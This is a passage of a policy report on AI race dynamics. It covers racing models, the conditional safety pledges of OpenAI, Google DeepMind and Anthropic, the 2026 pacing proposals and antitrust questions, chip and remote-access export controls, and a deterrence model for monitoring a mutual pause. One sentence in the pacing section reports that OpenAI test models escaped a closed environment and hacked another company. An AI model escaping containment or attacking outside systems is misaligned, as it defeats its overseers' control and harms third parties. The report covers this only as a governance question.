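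Extra competitors make this worse by shrinking the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is 1/3 with two teams and only 1/6 with five. The paper also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. An arrangement that lets rivals check each other's safeguards may therefore be safer if it does not also reveal who is ahead.

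The figures are only illustrative, because real companies share a market instead of competing for a single prize, and nobody can measure the chance of disaster. But the model explains why a promise to be cautious might depend on how close the competition is, and the companies have written that condition into their policies.

### The pledges and their conditions

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it provided for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. "We may adjust our requirements," it wrote, but only after meeting four conditions:

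- rigorously confirming that the risks had really changed
- publicly acknowledging the adjustment
- judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- still keeping its safeguards at a more protective level

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the public acknowledgement is the only one outsiders can easily check.

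Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It did not define how similar those measures had to be.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the most. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. Its most important provision, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

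| Version | Commitment to hold back | Allowance for what others do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Could loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
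| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Part of the commitment itself |

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to doing alone.

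Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which depend on its competitors and apply to "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
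- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risks, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic wrote in the same document that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the racing model, this is also when the leader can take the fewest safety precautions without falling behind.

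Suppose two companies both pledged to match careful competitors. Both would hold back if each could see that the other was careful, but if neither could see this, both could race without breaking their pledges. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies, and hopes that companies will demonstrate their safeguards in ways others can verify.

### Withdrawn promises and conditional ones

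OpenAI's published policy allows it to lower its safeguards after a rival's release if it meets four conditions. Google DeepMind has had its own condition in writing since February 2025. A company that uses such a condition is keeping its pledge, even if people think the pledge is too weak.

Anthropic's case is less clear. It removed the requirement to pause before any pause was required, using the policy's own procedure for changes. Earlier versions of the policy also had conditions, though narrower ones, so the 2023 pledge was never wholly unconditional. But the 2026 revision went well beyond using an existing exception, because it removed a general rule and kept only commitments for particular situations.

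Earlier sections of this report used two tests: whether others had relied on a limit, and whether they had any warning. Policymakers had relied on company policies of this kind, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic commits only to publishing a revision by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. The commentator thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The change fits this report's neutral sense of "defection", since Anthropic openly departed from a limit that others had relied on.

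The revision also added obligations. Anthropic must now publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic's main reason for proceeding is that its model adds little to the risk rivals already create, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. This check is useful because every company in a race can make that argument at the same time, and many small contributions can add up to a large risk.

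### The attempts at a common pace in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, which is the argument Anthropic had made in February. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

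The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but their views differed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

OpenAI also slowed down alone for a time. After the escape, it paused one form of training and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It has since released Astra models. The accident gave OpenAI a reason to pause that its competitors did not have.

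On 12 September Amodei published a call for the whole industry to slow its gains in capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path forward. However, none of the three committed his company to a limit on the speed of development.

At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei welcomed it but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, 2026, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*).

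His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, therefore proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between advances in capability and progress on safeguards. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar thought this far too little and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

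| | Wait before a new model helps build the next |
|---|---|
| What Anthropic is doing alone | 14 days |
| What Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer | 60 to 90 days |

The gap between the two periods roughly measures how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its American rivals must wait too. Amodei also asked Congress to tighten controls on chips for China, including by passing the MATCH Act. His plan depends on the supplier coalition, because a lead over China gives American companies room to slow down, and more sales of chips and machines to China would reduce that room.

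### Competition law

A company is free to slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to do so could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts accept no justification for some agreements, such as price fixing, which they treat as illegal *per se*. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

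Holland & Knight explains that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, which is illegal per se if restricting output is its only purpose. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own schedule, would carry much less legal risk. A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

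*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a European precedent closer to AI. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that protects the public, but they too would be agreeing with rivals on how fast to innovate.

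In September four American subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action claiming that the companies behind them had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accept that safety may require slower development but object to companies deciding this privately. They date the alleged coordination to the July letter, so even public statements in favour of restraint can expose companies to legal costs.

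AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Officials have been unenthusiastic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a concrete concern. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. Guidance would leave some risk because it tells companies when the government will not sue but does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

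Antitrust law also makes a private agreement harder to sustain. Like most of the price-fixing cartels described earlier, AI companies would need to exchange information, such as their training plans and release dates, and Mondaq lists these among the most legally sensitive subjects. Outside evaluators can partly replace this exchange because they can report on each company separately, without the companies coordinating.

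Legislation would solve both problems. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and a regulator can penalise any company that exceeds the limit, whether or not it agreed to it. A cautious company would then be less likely to be the only one holding back. This gives companies a good reason to ask a government to bind them all, though they might have other reasons too.

### Publicity, self-interest and restraint

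Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly objected that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) had called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

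The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. The fixed costs of testing and auditing burden small companies most, so a badly drafted law could protect the leaders. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier restricts the leaders and gives other companies time to catch up. It could still benefit the leaders if it reduced what they must spend to stay ahead of one another, which is why competition authorities distrust such arrangements even when the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

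A harsher view is that the pledges are mainly publicity. In its favour, Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment before ever having to act on it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave themselves ways out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

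Anthropic's actions are the best evidence against the view that companies make these pledges only for publicity. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" given how close the competition is, and Google had released four new models in the weeks before he announced it. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. A company that wanted only good publicity could get it with smaller concessions.

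Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risks. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it will give up part of a lead for safety, but not all of it. It does not show that a longer pause would hand the lead to a less careful rival, because no leading company has tried one. How much a rival would gain depends on whether it could keep advancing without the leader's work to copy, and whether the leader's customers and staff would leave because of a delay of months.

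Congress has not passed a law that would test the companies' stated willingness. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have called for a bill. The White House may resist it. Anthropic must also decide in January whether to extend the training delay, which Amodei has said it will do if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

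## How limits on computing differ from limits on goods

American AI companies can slow down more safely if chip controls keep China short of computing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Big data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse particular buyers, officials can measure computing power in standard units, and very few companies make the chips. Training data and programming methods have none of these advantages.

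Those points hold best when a chip leaves the factory. After that, a chip differs from oil or grain because its owner can rent it to customers in other countries, it works for years, and it produces models that anyone with access can copy.

### Chips are easy to count until someone resells them

Nvidia knows how many chips it ships and reports the revenue every quarter, so a government that let it sell openly to China could not hide the sales for long. Allies can therefore easily monitor the openly licensed part of the trade.

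Because few companies make AI chips, a government can also interrupt a country's supply quickly by instructing two of them, which would not be possible with oil or grain. A Chinese company can design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Until November 2026, foreign factories and packaging companies could clear some of these chips themselves by certifying them. A new American rule now generally requires the designer to have approval. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, TSMC and Samsung soon began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu, and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

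Officials lose track of AI chips once the first buyer resells them. The chips are also worth so much for their size that smuggling on a useful scale takes much smaller cargoes than it would for oil. At $25,000 each, a thousand H200s are worth as much as about 300,000 barrels of oil at $80 a barrel. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Grunewald and Fist 2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about chips after the first sale.

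The quantities since then may be larger. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That would be 250,000 chips at $30,000 each, though nobody has publicly established how many, if any, went to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026) reports that a data centre used by China Telecom contained Blackwell Ultra chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

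Smuggling is still a minor source of computing for China. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggling would supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and rented data centres abroad nearly a third, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The United States has since restricted renting, so the forecast is out of date.

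### Renting computing without moving a chip

A buyer has to take delivery of oil to use it, but a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without importing them. It can rent the chips, send its data to them and get a trained model back without anything passing through customs. The data centre's owner may be the only party outside China that knows who the customer is.

Renting also gives the host country more reason to cheat, because it gets investment, construction work and tax revenue without exporting anything. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, calls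 remote access a "path of least resistance" around limits on physical chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026, rented computing made up about a fifth of all China's AI computing and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all Chinese computing at more than a third, and it lowered that figure after building a new model.

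However, a company that rents computing is easier to punish than one that buys chips. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes, but nobody can switch off a chip that a Chinese company already has in Beijing. Operators also need new chips every year to stay in business, which makes them vulnerable to American pressure. In early November, after American officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. One can argue for permitting some supervised rentals, because Washington can later withdraw the computing they give Chinese companies. That argument holds only if somebody checks who the customers are and what they do.

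### The American rule of 16 November 2026

BIS issued its rule on remote access after a dispute inside the government. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual admission for the issuing agency. It says the rule is meant to ensure that companies cannot get around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

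The rule measures computing in *total processing performance* (TPP), which BIS calculates from a chip's peak speed and the size of the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- **New supplies.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. BIS adds up the computing in data centres that share work.
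- **Chips already abroad.** An operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold needs a licence even if its chips arrived earlier. Operators already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
- **Shipments to five countries.** Supplying advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence, whatever the chips will be used for.

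Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers also need a licence if the computing will be used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by hiring a European developer to rent the chips for it.

News reports disagreed about the threshold because they converted it into different chips. According to National Law Review, the 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s or 334 of the newer Blackwell B200s. China is thought to rent 1.2 million H100s, which operators would have to divide among almost 1,600 data centres that shared no work to keep each one below the threshold.

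A supplier must find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. This differs from the agreements described earlier, in which silence usually protected cheats.

#### What the rule leaves out

The data centre control does not apply to computing used only for a *commercial recommender system*, which ranks or suggests products, videos or other content, provided the exporter reports it. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. This exemption could be large. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, said that a broad reading would create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor that serve Chinese tenants, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video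 platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model within a day.

Buyers with American headquarters need no licence in the five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports, but they are still subject to the data centre control. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could try to rent capacity in them, although ChinaTalk expects officials to address this.

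The legal basis for limiting remote access is also uncertain. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over such access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it lacked this power. The Congressional Budget Office also wrote in its cost estimate, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, that BIS had no such authority. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

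#### What it may cost and achieve

BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, which would be a small burden, but lost sales matter more. CBO judged that the related bill would cost companies more than $206 million in compliance and lost revenue, the level at which it must flag a burden on the private sector. That figure is a minimum for the bill, not the BIS measure, and gives little indication of the actual cost. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that limiting remote access would probably also slow AI development in the United States.

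ChinaTalk measures the rule's benefit by how much later China reaches a given amount of frontier computing than it would have without the rule. Each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, a six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require stopping about half. The result depends mostly on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which earlier held back action against Megaspeed. BIS has at least refused to help the rented pool grow. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, nearly as much computing as China's entire rented pool, for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

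Beijing objects mainly to the rule's reach. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" that interfered in China's normal cooperation with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also appealed to settle the matter by consultation. The ministry had taken no major countermeasure by early December.

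This may be partly because the rule helps some Chinese companies. The day after its release, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that domestic chipmakers "have the whole Chinese market". Beijing already wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the rule removes one of the alternatives.

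### Chips that keep working after supply stops

Russia and Saudi Arabia flooded the oil market in March 2020 but repaired their agreement within five weeks. Refiners burned or stored the extra oil, and the next month's cuts worked much as they would have before the price war. A coalition that withholds chips cannot recover this way, because if one member sells for a year and then returns to the limit, the buyer can keep using the chips it received. Cloud companies typically expect servers to last five or six years.

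A permanent delivery weakens punishment. The target has less reason to fear another cut-off because it keeps what it has and can stockpile before the next one. The other members have less left to protect because the target already has part of what they meant to deny it. In the model, C falls for everybody and does not recover when the cheat returns. Chipmaking machines last even longer than chips, but they need servicing, so their suppliers keep some influence that a chip seller loses on delivery.

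Rapid growth in computing offsets some of this. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips in place today will make up about 30 percent of the stock in a year and 9 percent in two. A single year of sales to China therefore damages an American lead only temporarily, provided the limit returns and growth continues elsewhere. The harm lasts longer if the worry is a particular use, such as designing a weapon, because a machine powerful enough for that today will still be powerful enough in five years. The rate of growth also matters for any pause in training, because computing can pile up during the pause.

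### Models and methods that nobody can take back

An AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are stored as a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly, and Meta could not recover the copies by requesting takedowns.

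Copying hides cheating, because the original stays where it was, and it lets the cheater benefit for longer. In the earlier example, with T = 16, C = 10, R = 4 and δ = 0.6, a cheater gained 6 once and lost 9 later. Suppose one party to a mutual limit secretly trains a model and keeps using it after the other party finds out. If the model is worth 3 in every later round, the cheater gets 7 instead of 4 in each of those rounds. The later loss falls from 9 to 4.5, which is less than the gain of 6, so the agreement fails. A limit on AI development therefore needs stronger penalties than a limit on oil production, or must catch violations before training ends.

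The US government tried to control model weights directly. BIS's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence to export the unpublished weights of some advanced models. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. BIS never enforced the control and dropped it in November 2026. A licence requirement can stop a company from openly sending its weights abroad, but it does little to prevent theft.

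Methods spread even without theft. Engineers publish papers and change jobs, and a developer can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. ChinaTalk considers this one reason the gap between American and Chinese models is probably narrower than the gap in computing. The earlier estimate that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind is for their models. A rule that delays China's computing by six months would probably delay its models by less.

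Chip controls still affect copied models. Someone who steals a model gets its abilities at once but needs a great deal of computing to run it for millions of users. ChinaTalk points out that the November threshold is low enough to cover large services as well as training. A few dangerous uses, such as planning a cyberattack, might need far fewer chips.

### Many weak chips and an ageing threshold

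A refinery cannot make up for missing oil by buying more of a weaker kind, but a buyer denied the best chips can partly make up for them by buying more of the weaker ones. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits, has a total processing performance of 2,368, so by that measure matching one H200 takes nearly seven H20s. It takes more in practice, because chips that work together must spend time exchanging data. This substitution takes a lot of money and electricity, but it reduces the value of what the coalition denies.

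CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that when BIS issued the first American controls in October 2022, it failed to foresee how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS also relied too much on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. In October 2023 BIS stopped using interconnect speed and added a limit on *performance density*, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one.

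Chinese companies mix older Nvidia chips with domestic ones as a substitute for newer Nvidia chips, but Pak reports that this does not work for companies competing at the cutting edge. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told her that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that Chinese chipmakers have not kept up with demand. He thought this could start to change in 2027, after four years of work to replace the tools America withholds.

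Better methods cause a separate problem by reducing the computing a given result requires. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A data centre with 758 H100s, right at the November threshold, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, an equally capable model would need an eighth of the computing, and the same data centre could train it in about sixteen months. If computing needs halved only every fourteen months, training would take just over three years.

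Newer work suggests that the slower case may be closer to the truth for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from methods that help much more at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models was far slower than researchers had assumed. Companies with the most computing power therefore benefit most from new methods, and a threshold set to catch small users goes out of date more slowly.

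A fixed threshold also becomes stricter in one respect as chips improve. It equals 758 H100s but only 223 of Nvidia's B300s, so smaller businesses will exceed it. BIS will have to lower it to keep up with better methods and raise it to avoid burdening ordinary customers.

### Six goods compared

Machine tools, which Toshiba and Kongsberg sold to the Soviet Union, resemble AI chips more closely than oil or grain do.

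| | Can others see a breach? | What does the buyer keep when supply stops? | What can replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Often, from tankers and prices, though not always whose oil it is | Stocks for weeks or months | Almost identical oil from other producers |
| Grain | Usually, because governments announce export bans | Stocks until the next harvest or so | Other crops, or more planting next season |
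| Machine tools | Poorly, once a buyer has installed them | A machine that works for decades with parts and servicing | Older or less precise machines |
| AI chips | Well at the first sale, poorly after resale | Chips that work for several years | More of a weaker chip, or domestic chips |
| Rented computing | Buildings are visible, but customers are not | Nothing except the models already trained | Another operator, including in the United States |
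| Model weights | Hardly at all | A permanent copy | Distillation, or published models |

The table suggests that Sastry, Heim and colleagues were right that chips are easier to control than weights or methods. The concentration of chipmaking has allowed Washington to impose limits that Russia or Saudi Arabia could not impose on oil. Evidence since 2024 gives less support to the idea that big data centres are easy to detect. Outsiders can find them, but it is harder to establish who uses them. Almost all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three locations in Johor. Researchers can estimate its size from public information but can only infer who uses it. Washington allowed these rentals to grow for four years after it first restricted the chips.

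The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to include security mechanisms that help establish their location. The American chip industry's trade group, SIA (2026), opposes the requirement as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and says that it could damage trust in American products abroad. SIA's members would bear the cost, so they have a financial reason to object, but Beijing's suspicion of Nvidia's chips lends some support to the concern about trust. A location check would also not identify customers who use the chips remotely.

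### Telling military from civilian uses

BIS justifies its controls on military grounds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) aimed to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its armed forces. The 2026 rule cites weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). However, most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, and the same chip can also do military work.

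In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that states can sometimes agree to limit a technology that has both military and civilian uses. In their view, the chances of agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces.

Rivals can check compliance from a distance when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, as a battleship differs from a cargo ship. When the two look alike, inspectors have to go inside. A country can accept this if the technology sits in a few separate places, as uranium enrichment does, because inspectors will see little else. If the technology is spread through the economy and the armed forces, an inspection close enough to catch cheating would also expose commercial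 and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe find that agreements are least likely when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because any inspection will reveal either too little to reassure the rival or too much for the host to accept.

Computing seems to be one of the goods whose uses are hard to tell apart from outside. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals, game studios and an army, and its cooling and power supply look the same whichever customer is using it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side then expects its cheating to go unseen, so the prospect of a later loss does less to deter it.

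The argument applies mainly to mutual limits. A supplier coalition does not need China's permission to inspect anything, and BIS mostly avoids the problem by asking who owns the customer instead of what the customer is doing. But the controls therefore also stop harmless uses, so suppliers lose more sales. The exemption for recommender systems reduces these losses, but it requires BIS to distinguish one use from another on chips in Johor using only the exporters' reports and the operators' records.

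A mutual limit on AI development might avoid part of the difficulty if it covered military and civilian work alike. The 2026 proposals concern how fast any developer may build more capable models, so inspectors would need to recognise very large training runs, whatever their purpose. Such a run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks, unlike most other work. But a company can spread training over more sites or a longer time, and better methods make each run smaller. Inspectors would still have to enter data centres that hold a rival's most valuable commercial secrets.

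## Detecting a secret advance in time to answer it

A mutual limit on AI development can fail even if both governments want it and are keeping to it. Suppose the United States and China have paused work on more capable models. Each knows that the other could restart in secret and pull ahead before being detected. If either government stops expecting to detect a restart in time to respond, it has a reason to leave the agreement.

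A party's *response window* is the time it has to notice a rival's secret advance and answer it before the advance becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculated how long this window might be and how it shrinks during a pause. The paper tests agreements like Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project under which the two countries would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

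### What a pause is worth to each government

In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both stop research that makes models more capable and continue safety research. Gan gives each government a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control, which two racing countries can expect to split equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

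| Payoff | What the country does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Advances in secret, and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C | Pauses, as the rival does | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R | Races, as the rival does | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | Waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0. Each would get 1.5 more if both paused: 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. In the repeated game described earlier, a country that cheated feared losing its gains in later rounds. Here it fears that its rival will find out in time and restart, leaving the cheater with R instead of T.

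### How much monitoring deters, and how much is worth paying for

Inspectors in the model uncover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If the response window is *w* months long, the chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). On average, cheating is therefore worth

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Keeping the agreement is worth C. It is at least as good as cheating when

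e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. When the pause starts, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has a 12-month window and *m* must be at least 0.0319. At that rate inspectors take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and they have a 68 percent chance of missing it for the whole window. This is still enough to deter cheating, because cheating successfully gains only 0.7 over keeping the agreement, while getting caught loses 1.5.

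Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Each country pays η (eta) for each unit of *m*, and will join only if C − ηm is at least R. The most monitoring that both will pay for is therefore

m ≤ (C − R)/η

With η = 27, this is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than the countries are willing to pay. The two limits are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Even with a longer window, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

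Deterring a rival requires a much lower rate of findings than being nearly sure of catching it. To reduce the chance of an undetected advance from 68 to 10 percent, the countries would need about 0.192 findings a month, and each would lose 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. A government that trusts its rival to act in its own interest can accept the lower rate, but one that fears its rival has misjudged the odds, or values winning more than it admits, may not.

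### Why the window shrinks

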